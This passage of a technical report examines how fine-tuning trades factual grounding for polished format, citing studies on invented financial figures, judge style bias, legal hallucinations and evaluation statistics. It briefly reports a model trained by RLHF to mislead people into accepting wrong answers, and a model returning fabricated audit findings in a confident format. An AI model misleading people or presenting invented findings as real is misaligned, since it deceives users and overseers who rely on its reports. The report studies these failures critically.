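| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 0.852 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 0.860 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the preference score by nearly 12 points, while factual accuracy fell by about 2.5 points. The rise is much larger than the variation between runs of the starting model, which scored from 37.8% to 39.8%. The fall in accuracy is less certain because it amounts to only six of the 229 factual questions. For example, if the fine-tuned model had lost seven correct answers and gained one, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.07.

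The result also depends on when training stops. Accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning rose to 0.869 after three epochs, higher than the starting model's, then fell to 0.803 after four and 0.795 after five. The preference score in the table comes from the fourth epoch and the accuracy from the fifth. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that ordinary instruction data damages knowledge, and better evidence that a preference score can rise a lot without a matching improvement in factual accuracy.

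### Models fine-tuned on science

Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared existing models instead of training their own. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, each asking for a 200-word paragraph about a scientific concept. Seven of the 18 models were scientific models fine-tuned from general ones. The models wrote from memory, so this study also measures whether their claims are true, as far as survey papers and web pages can establish that.

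As a group, the scientific models did worse on both measures of factual support. Their wording was more assertive, although they gave their own words lower probabilities. All these differences were statistically significant, but with thousands of paragraphs even a tiny difference would be. A better guide is *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

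| Measure | Cohen's d | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore, checked against survey papers | 0.15 | scientific models lower |
| VeriScore, checked against web pages | 0.13 | scientific models lower |
| Assertive wording | 0.15 | scientific models higher |
| Probability given to their own words | 0.36 | scientific models lower |

If scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.15 would mean that a random paragraph from a general model would beat one from a scientific model about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. These comparisons also weren't paired, and the general group included two Llama 2 chat models that none of the scientific models started from.

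The seven pairs are more informative. The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after fine-tuning. Abu Ahmad and colleagues calculated VeriScore for only three of the pairs.

| Starting model → scientific model | FActScore | VeriScore | Claims per paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 65.2 → 59.8 | 59.4 → 54.9 | 17.1 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 66.7 → 60.4 | – | 18.5 → 15.4 |
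| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 67.1 → 60.5 | – | 22.2 → 24.6 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 66.0 → 60.8 | – | 24.7 → 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 65.0 → 62.8 | 60.4 → 62.9 | 17.8 → 19.2 |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 62.7 → 63.2 | – | 16.4 → 16.9 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 65.6 → 65.5 | 66.2 → 65.3 | 17.6 → 17.3 |

The four models based on Qwen lost 5 to 7 points on FActScore, while the two SciTulu models hardly changed. OpenScholar scored lower on FActScore but higher on VeriScore. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think the higher VeriScore probably comes from OpenScholar's retrieval system, in which case the comparison reflects more than the effect of fine-tuning.

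The number of claims may explain the score changes just as well. VeriScore is an F1@K score, here with a target of 19 claims, so it rewards longer answers. If the share of supported claims had stayed the same, going from 17.8 claims to 19.2 would have raised the score from 60.4 to about 62.8, and going from 17.1 to 14.4 would have lowered SciLitLLM 7B's score from 59.4 to about 54.1. Both estimates are close to the actual scores. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that fine-tuning changed how much these models wrote more than how accurate they were.

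Length can't explain the lower FActScores of the two S1-Base models, because they made more claims than their starting models. But this version of FActScore agreed with human labels only slightly more often than chance. It matched 61% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.05, on claims by two other models that people had judged worth checking. VeriScore's kappa was 0.27, which may be inflated because the labellers saw the same web extracts that VeriScore used.

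The finding about assertive wording also applies to only some of the models. Four of the seven scientific models were more assertive than their starting models, and four gave their own words lower probabilities, but only S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B did both. The largest rise in assertiveness was from 4.85 to 4.91 on a scale from 1 to 6. The most consistent result was that all seven did worse than their starting models on CiteVal, a score based on whether the works a model cites exist.

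The scientific models differ in their training data and methods, and the study has no controls, so it can't show what caused any of the changes. The study gives developers no reason to expect training on scientific papers to make a model more accurate. The evidence that such training does harm is weaker.

### Memorised figures in financial summaries

The most direct evidence about grounding comes from Li and Liu's *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026). They trained Mistral 7B Instruct for one epoch on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, covering summaries, key points and risk factors. They then trained a second version further on 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculations.

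The first version's scores rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for listing key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risk factors. Li and Liu attribute these gains to better structure and coverage. Its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, mainly because it invented revenue, cash flow and growth figures. These scores are rough because an automatic scorer rated only ten outputs per task, but the results of the larger test are consistent with them.

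That test used 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from companies' annual filings. Half of each kind contained no absolute amounts, although they could contain percentages. A program looked for amounts with a currency sign or code and flagged those it couldn't trace to the source. These are the shares of summaries that it flagged:

| Source texts | Starting model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
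| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real, no amounts (40) | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Real, with amounts (40) | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The starting model's 35% is misleading. Li and Liu found that the program had flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly from the filings. The clean comparison is on the 120 texts without amounts, where there was nothing to copy. The starting model gave an invented amount for 0.8% of them, the first fine-tuned version for 96.7% and the second for 90.0%. No plausible error in the program could explain a gap of that size. (The paper's abstract gives a rate of 98% for the second version over all 240 texts, but its tables give 90.8%.)

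The fine-tuned versions repeated many of the same figures from one summary to the next. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second version's. Neither figure appeared in any of the starting model's summaries. One filing reported that data centre revenue had risen 142% and gave no amounts. The starting model kept the 142%. The first fine-tuned version replaced it with 13% growth and also reported revenue of $1.3 billion, operating cash flow of $1,038 million and a decline in operating income, none of which was in the text.

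The models had evidently memorised typical figures along with the typical form of a financial summary. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a similar finding, in which a model's newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A tester can easily check for this by counting how often the same figure appears in answers about unrelated documents.

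### What caused the inventions

Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations made the problem worse. Over all 240 texts, the program flagged 82.5% of the first version's summaries and 90.8% of the second's. They report that the two versions differed on 46 texts, with a McNemar statistic of 7.85. This corresponds to a split of 33 to 13 and a p-value of 0.005.

But the whole increase comes from texts that contain amounts. On the other texts, the second version invented figures slightly less often than the first. The increase could still be real, because nearly all the program's false alarms in a hand-checked sample were on the starting model's summaries. The increase may mean that the second version was worse at using figures in the source, rather than more likely to fill gaps.

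The second version also had three and a half times as much training data, so Li and Liu trained a control on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. The program flagged 64.6% of the control's summaries, 26 percentage points fewer than the second version's, and they attribute the difference to the type of data. However, on synthetic texts the control repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit, which left little room for invented figures. They accept that this makes the control look better than the first version, but maintain that it doesn't affect the comparison with the second. It must affect both comparisons, because both use the control's low rate as the baseline.

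The study had no control to test whether the financial content mattered. That would have required a model trained on 1,000 summaries from another field. The study also does not identify which training examples the memorised figures came from.

The study covers one older 7-billion-parameter model and one set of synthetic training data. Two thirds of the 240 test texts were also synthetic, and similar texts provide less evidence than the same number of independent documents would. The result shows that a short, inexpensive fine-tuning run can almost eliminate a model's ability to leave a figure out. It doesn't show how often this happens in newer or larger models, or when the training answers are faithful to their sources.

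### How the studies fit together

In each study, fine-tuning improved or changed the form of a model's answers without a matching improvement in their content. Preference scores rose on Alpaca, some scientific models became more assertive, and the financial lists became better organised. A tester who looked only at these features would have missed the lost facts and the invented revenue. Developers can also design fine-tuning to reduce hallucination, so testers have to measure its effect each time.

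The studies report different amounts of harm, mostly because they measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues count facts that a model used to get right and now gets wrong. Abu Ahmad and colleagues score whole paragraphs of general knowledge, most of which any of the models could write about equally well. Li and Liu test what a model does when the source lacks a figure that it was trained to supply. Only this last test measures grounding, and it produced by far the largest effect.

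The results conflict more sharply on how much training it takes to cause harm. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the damage came late, and stopping early avoided it. The financial model was inventing figures after one epoch. One likely reason is that an isolated fact appears only once per epoch, while a stock phrase with a typical figure may appear in hundreds of examples, so the model learns the phrase quickly. If so, early stopping protects a model's knowledge but not its ability to leave a field empty.

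The explanations differ too. The made-up names suggest that a general habit of answering plays little part in forgetting, but the financial model seems to have acquired that very habit. Both could be true. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the starting model could answer, so their experiment can't show whether fine-tuning also made the model more likely to answer questions it should have declined. For the same reason, we can't assume that self-distillation would have prevented the invented revenue figures. Self-distillation keeps a model close to a copy that has already learned the format, and could preserve the fault if that copy fills every field.

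## Why a well-formatted invention can be worse than a plain grounded answer

Li and Liu's financial model wrote better-organised lists than its starting model and also invented revenue. A developer choosing between such a model and a plainer one needs a reason to rank grounding above style. The usual argument has four steps:

1. A format fault is easy to see, and a program can often repair it.
2. An invention is hard to see, and nobody can repair it without the source.
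3. Polish makes people trust an answer more and check it less.
4. People are therefore more likely to act on a polished invention.

By this argument, Answer B in the Leeds example is better than Answer A. The third step has the weakest evidence, but the conclusion depends on it less than one might expect.

### What each repair takes

A program that expects five fields rejects B before anyone relies on it, and a second request can fix the layout. Filling in B's missing dividend, however, requires going back to the results.

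A passes the same check, so its £3.3 billion figure stays until someone looks for it in the source and doesn't find it.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, give an extreme example of invented content in a perfect format. They planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers. Some were misspellings, some reversed a claim, and some were absurd, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers:

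| Papers given to the model | Planted errors | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 |
| 10, in batches of seven and three | 30 | 18 |
| 48, in six batches of eight | 144 | 4 |

In the last round, the model returned exactly the table the researchers had requested, with a page number, the supposed original wording and an explanation for each finding, and no mention of any difficulty. The findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which appear in none of the papers. These findings had the same form as the genuine ones in the earlier rounds.

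Parekh and colleagues present this as a collapse under larger batches. But the last batches had eight papers each and one of the earlier ones had seven, so batch size alone is an unlikely cause. The prompts linked to the papers instead of including their text, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have failed to retrieve them. They also tested only one model, once per round. The study illustrates the problem well but doesn't show how common it is.

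Their remedy is to have a program search the paper for each reported error and reject any that isn't there. This weakens the second step of the argument, because some inventions are easy to catch automatically. The same check would catch the £3.3 billion, since that figure isn't in the Leeds results. It wouldn't work for "management expects continued growth", because a source can support a claim like that without using any of the same words.

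Checking legal work is similarly divided between programs and people. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. The tool catches invented cases, but a person has to read a real case to tell whether it supports the point. Testers should therefore run the automated checks first and have people review only the claims that a program can't settle.

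### Whether polish sways people

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On a test of factual questions, however, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and some did worse. One answer copied ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

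Fine-tuning can improve factual accuracy. When the researchers trained a model on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions, it became much more accurate on questions of that kind. The other models, trained on a broad mixture of conversations, had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer in an assertive or a cautious tone, then compared crowd workers' error labels with their own. The workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' labels showed the opposite. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but this could partly be because better answers sound more assertive. These findings matter for fine-tuning because some of the scientific models in Abu Ahmad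 and colleagues' study became more assertive than their starting models.

The most worrying result came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference tuning, to train a small model to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide whether each choice was right. Preference tuning barely changed the model's accuracy, but people accepted its wrong answers much more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

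*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious flaws in the training. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, and preference tuning then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested one of the three original settings and didn't repeat the human study.

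The original result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference tuning makes models misleading. It is still some evidence about people, because those who were short of time accepted more of the model's wrong answers, whatever made it more persuasive.

More recent studies suggest that the effect depends on the reader. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared answers from models with web search. For about 800 of the conversations, they had a model check whether the cited pages supported the claims. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones, almost as strongly (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). These are correlations, so voters may have preferred the answers with irrelevant citations for other reasons.

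By contrast, researchers who rated answers about scientific literature in *SciArena* (2025) preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and answer length swayed them less than half as much as it swayed Search Arena's users. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, and rose by 1.8 points when its lead in variety of sources grew by one standard deviation. These raters knew their subject and had access to the cited sources, advantages that many readers of a company's summaries won't have.

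Tone may also matter less than Hosking and colleagues' results suggest. *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study of medical advice from a chatbot, found that whether the phrasing was confident or tentative had little effect on users. But participants generally rated the chatbot as confident with either phrasing, so they may not have noticed the tentative wording. If so, adding "may" or "possibly" to an invented figure would do little to protect a reader.

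### Whether polish sways judges

Language models used as judges seem easier to sway than people. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered one model's answers in several ways and measured how much of its score it lost:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
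| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalised the compressed and sarcastic versions far more than it penalised a serious error, even though the instructions for both versions were to keep every factual claim. In a separate comparison, judges rated answers overall and on five criteria, and the style ratings matched the overall ratings almost perfectly.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a similar bias in newer models. Five judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and lists. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which a judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose:

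| Judge | Preference for markdown |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 points |
| GPT-4o | 10 points |

Two people also compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, the four most biased judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found a smaller difference between models and people. Its reward models' preferences were closer to people's on structured layout than on any other feature it tested, while its judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

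The judges in these studies chose the better answer overall without a source to check the answers against. A judge like this could easily prefer A of the two Leeds answers. Developers who use such preferences to choose between fine-tuned versions risk selecting for the template and ignoring the invented revenue. A judge that labels each claim against the source has less opportunity to reward layout, so its labels should stay separate from any overall preference score.

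### Whether people check less and act on errors

Someone can prefer a polished answer and still check it before acting on it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked at checking directly in its *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), which analysed 9,830 conversations. About 12% of them produced an artifact such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In those conversations, users were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

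We would expect this from the third step, but Anthropic offers other explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and users may test code or show a draft to a colleague outside the conversation. The differences are also small.

Studies show that medical staff sometimes act on wrong AI advice, though how often varies a lot. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of them. Dermatologists did much better in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), keeping their own decision in 85.6% of cases where the AI's advice was wrong. However, they also rarely took its advice when it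 was right and they were wrong, so they seem to have ignored the AI more than they recognized its errors.

The dermatologists could also compare the advice with their own diagnosis, but someone who asks for a summary because they haven't read the report has nothing to check the summary against. Neither study varied how polished the advice looked, so they show that people act on errors, but not that polish makes people more likely to do so.

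### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide the best public record of inventions that people acted on. A fake citation looks like a real one, and people keep filing them even though a lawyer can check in seconds whether a case exists. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about invented material listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total eleven months earlier as 712. Most cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

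In 2026, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that three of the lawyer's filings had contained fictitious citations. A missing heading or a misnumbered page would hardly have led to these penalties.

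The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database had only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin has evidently added more than 200 older cases since then, so the recent quarters may grow too.

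Robert also links to a report that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. If so, a lookup tool will be unable to catch a larger share of the remaining errors. Hicks cites a test in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

The database can't show how often inventions get through. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out every fake citation that nobody noticed. Nor has anyone counted all the filings that people prepared with AI. Charlotin doesn't think the number of cases is large, all things considered.

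### A cost model

Whether a well-formatted invention is worse than a plain grounded answer depends on how often each fault occurs and how much harm it does. In a hypothetical comparison of 100 answers from each of two models, the polished model makes one format fault and ten inventions, and readers miss seven of the inventions. The plain model makes 25 format faults but only two inventions, and readers miss one of them.

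| Fault | Cost of each | Polished model | Plain model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnoticed invention | 50 | 7 × 50 = 350 | 1 × 50 = 50 |
| Noticed invention | 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Format fault | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 25 × 1 = 25 |
| **Total** | | **366** | **80** |

The polished model costs more than four times as much, although it has almost no format faults. If a format fault costs $f$ instead of 1, the totals are equal when

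$$365 + f = 55 + 25f, \quad\text{which gives}\quad f = \frac{310}{24} \approx 12.9$$

The polished model is therefore the better choice when the penalty for a format fault is more than about 13, or roughly a quarter of the penalty for an unnoticed invention.

Most of the gap between the two models would remain even if polish did not hide inventions. If readers noticed half of each model's inventions, the polished model's total would fall from 366 to 276, still far above the plain model's 80. If instead both models made two inventions, and readers noticed 30% of the polished model's and 50% of the plain one's, the totals would be 74 and 80, so the polished model would be slightly better.

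The polished model's main problem in this example is that it invents more. Readers' trust in polish adds to the harm but isn't enough to reverse the ranking, so the argument depends less on the mixed evidence about trust. Polish alone is therefore no reason to reject a model, and a tester has to measure how often each model invents something.

The levels of harm and the rates at which readers notice inventions are assumptions, and a tester should replace them with figures for the task. To estimate the noticing rates, the tester could give typical readers answers with known inventions, let them work as usual, and count the inventions they report.

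### When format or content matters more

Format faults can cost far more than 1 when software reads the answers. If every fault stops a process and costs 50, the polished model's total is 415 and the plain model's is 1,305. But a program can usually detect a fault and ask again. If a second request costs 1 and repairs four faults out of five, and each remaining fault costs 50, the average cost of a fault is

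$$1 + 0.2 \times 50 = 11$$

The plain model is then still cheaper, at 330 to 376. Without human readers, there is also nobody to notice inventions. If every invention costs 50, the break-even cost of a format fault rises from about 13 to about 17. Format should come first only if the software can't retry or repair an answer, or if a single failure is very expensive.

Some ungrounded claims are true and helpful, which lowers their average harm. In this example, nearly all of them would have to be true to change the result. If 95% of the unnoticed inventions were true and harmless, their average harm would be 2.5, and the totals would be nearly equal, at 33.5 and 32.5. Li and Liu's models were far less accurate than that, since they gave the same revenue figure for unrelated companies. Where background knowledge is useful, the developer can ask the model to put it in a separate field marked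 as not from the document, so readers know which claims to check elsewhere.

A more serious objection is that plain answers may leave out facts people need. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. Like an invention, an omission can go unnoticed, and B's missing dividend could mislead someone as badly as A's revenue figure. The cost model doesn't include omissions. The plain model leads by 286 points, but if an omission counted as much as an unnoticed invention, it would lose that lead by making six more omissions than the polished model.

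Making a model more cautious can make omissions worse. When Hosking and colleagues asked for a cautious, uncertain tone, the model refused reasonable requests in 24% of its answers, up from 3.5%. Refusals also lowered people's quality ratings more than any other type of error, including factual errors. If people stop reading a plain model's answers because they find them unhelpful or hard to use, they also miss the facts in those answers. With a penalty of 10 for each unread answer, the plain model would lose its advantage if people ignored 29 of every 100.

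A good template helps with both problems by showing readers where information is missing. If B had used the five fields and written "not stated" under revenue and outlook, a reader would have seen immediately that the dividend field was empty.

In fiction and brainstorming, people want the model to invent things. If inventions carry no penalty, the polished model's total is 1 and the plain model's is 25, so style should come first. But many creative tasks include facts that must be right. An advertisement for a kettle can describe an imaginary breakfast, but it shouldn't invent the kettle's capacity. For tasks like this, the tester should list the facts that must come from the source and count only ungrounded claims about those facts.

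## Choosing and training models with these measures

Suppose a company has to choose between two fine-tuned models that fill in the same five-field template. Model T follows every format rule in 99% of its answers, and the source supports 88% of its claims. For Model P, the figures are 80% and 97%.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest method is a weighted average. With equal weights, T scores 93.5 and P scores 88.5, so the company would pick T, which has four times P's rate of ungrounded claims. P scores higher only if grounding gets more than about 68% of the weight.

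The average also depends on whether grounding is measured per claim, as it is here, or per answer, like format compliance. If each answer makes five claims and errors are independent, 53% of T's answers and 86% of P's contain no ungrounded claims. Averaging those figures with format compliance gives T 75.9 and P 82.9, so P now scores higher with the same weights and answers.

In 100 answers, a one-point drop in format compliance means one more answer with a format fault, while a one-point drop in grounding means five more ungrounded claims. The first average therefore unintentionally gives one format fault the same weight as five ungrounded claims.

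A cost estimate makes this exchange rate explicit. In 100 answers, T makes 60 ungrounded claims and one format fault, while P makes 15 ungrounded claims and 20 format faults. The break-even calculation used for the polished and plain models shows that P is cheaper unless a format fault costs more than about 2.4 times as much as an ungrounded claim. The company can at least debate whether it does. But few companies know what an invented figure costs them, and a model that makes many ungrounded claims can still have the lower estimated cost if it saves enough elsewhere.

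The third method is to set a minimum standard for grounding and rank only the models that meet it. A limit of 5% ungrounded claims excludes T, at 12%, and admits P, at 3%. The developer can then try to improve P's format compliance with a second request or constrained decoding. Repairs can change the content, so the tester has to measure grounding again on the repaired answers, preferably with new documents. If format compliance rises to 96% but ungrounded claims rise to 6%, P no longer qualifies.

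A fixed limit of 5%, for example, would pass a model at 4.9% and fail one at 5.1%, though they barely differ, and someone still has to choose the number. A limit works best with a cost estimate, which can help set the limit and then rank the models that pass. The company should choose the limit before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to move it to suit a model it likes. If no model passes, the company should keep its existing process.

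### Why the limit applies to the upper end of the interval

A model with a measured rate of 3% can still have a true rate above 5%. If the 5% limit applied to the measured rate, a model whose true rate was over the limit would be more likely to pass a small test than a large one. With a true rate of 8%, it would pass about 23% of the time on 50 independent claims, but less than 1% of the time on 500. Applying the limit to the upper end of the confidence interval requires the developer to test enough claims to show that the true rate is probably below 5%.

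Claims from the same answer aren't independent, because a model that misreads a document may get several fields wrong. If each answer has $m$ claims and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then $n$ claims carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here are three possible tests of P, each with a measured rate of 3%. The upper ends come from the Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for low rates:

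| Test | Equivalent independent claims | Upper end of 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 independent claims | 200 | 6.4% |
| 500 independent claims | 500 | 4.9% |
| 500 claims from 100 answers, correlation 0.3 | 227 | 6.1% |

P passes only the second test. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 200 answers to pass.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for correlation in the data, and warns that intervals are too narrow without them. The software library evalci (2026) resamples whole groups of related items instead. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual bell-curve interval on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST lists poorly quantified uncertainty among the common faults of benchmark reports.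 If a judge supplied the labels, the interval must also account for the judge's errors.

A test that finds no ungrounded claims needs a different calculation, because resampling fully grounded answers always gives a rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no ungrounded claims among $n$ independent claims is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so if none of 300 claims is ungrounded, the upper bound on the rate is about 1%. Drug-safety specialists use this calculation, called the *rule of three*, for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

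If the 300 claims came from 60 answers, the bound could be as high as 5%. This happens when the claims in each answer are all right or all wrong together, because the test then amounts to only 60 observations.

### A separate minimum for coverage

Suppose Model N returns null for most fields. All its answers have a valid format and only 1% of its claims are ungrounded, so it beats P on both measures, but it reports just 30% of the wanted facts that the sources contain. A coverage minimum of, say, 85% would exclude N. This minimum should apply to the lower end of the interval for coverage. The company could reasonably choose the minimum by measuring the coverage of the summaries its staff write now.

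### A one-page report

The template below puts the main results on one page. Its order roughly follows the draft guidance that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft has three stages: setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

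| Entry | What to write |
| --- | --- |
| Use | The task, the readers, and what they do with the answers |
| Models | Starting model, fine-tuned model and any control, with versions |
| Limits | Highest ungrounded-claim rate, lowest coverage and lowest format compliance, with the date of the decision |
| Inputs | Number of documents, number of fields with and without an answer, and how the team kept the documents out of training |
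| Settings | Prompt, temperature, length limit, schema, search tools and runs per input |
| Claim rules | What counts as one claim, which claims the tester drops, and how much outside knowledge labellers may use |
| Labels | Hand-labelled claims per model, counts of agreement and disagreement, and the judge's version, sensitivity and specificity |
| Grounding | Ungrounded-claim rate with its interval, with and without claims that need outside knowledge; share of answers affected; claims per answer |
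| Coverage | Share of wanted facts reported, with its interval; right, wrong and abstained for answerable and unanswerable fields |
| Format | Share of answers that follow every rule, before and after repair, crossed with grounding |
| Comparison | Number of inputs on which only the starting model failed and on which only the fine-tuned model failed; the difference with its interval |
| Examples | The most harmful inventions, and any figure that recurs in answers about unrelated documents |
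| Decision | Pass or fail on each limit, number of versions tried, and what would require a new test |

Keeping some documents unused until the final test guards against choosing a version that passed only by luck.

### Training with a factuality score

Developers can also use measures like these to train a model. Most of the research concerns facts that models recall from memory, so it deals with truth rather than grounding.

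An early example is *FLAME*, by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024). Biographies written by a small Llama model had a FActScore of 39.1% without retrieved documents and 55.4% with them. Surprisingly, a model fine-tuned on the more accurate biographies scored 35.7%, slightly lower than the 37.9% for one fine-tuned on the biographies written without documents. The more accurate biographies probably contained facts that the model hadn't learned.

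FLAME uses the starting model's own answers as training examples for factual questions, and human answers for everything else. It then adds preference pairs based on a separate factuality score. On a larger Llama model, this raised the FActScore for biographies to 47.9%, from 42.3% with ordinary training. Its general answers won 51.2% of comparisons with those from ordinary training.

Lin and colleagues use separate scores because they expect a single score to give too little weight to factuality. However, choosing preference pairs by a weighted sum of the two scores gave almost the same results. Later attempts to reproduce FLAME had mixed results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) got an even higher score for biographies, but their model won only 37.7% of the general comparisons. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, FLAME's method of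 choosing training examples was no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

### F-DPO

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a form of preference tuning that doesn't need a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it makes the chosen answer $y_c$ more probable relative to the rejected one $y_r$. The margin $m$ measures how far this has gone since training began:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}$$

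where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. If the chosen answer is the more confident but false one, DPO teaches the model to prefer it.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a version called F-DPO:

1. A judge labels every answer as factual or hallucinated.
2. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, a program swaps them.
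3. If the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, the training formula uses $m - \lambda$ in place of $m$. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the loss high until the model prefers the factual answer by a wide margin.

Pairs in which both answers have the same label work as in ordinary DPO. The researchers trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some with errors that a model had planted. Their hallucination rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality:

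| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

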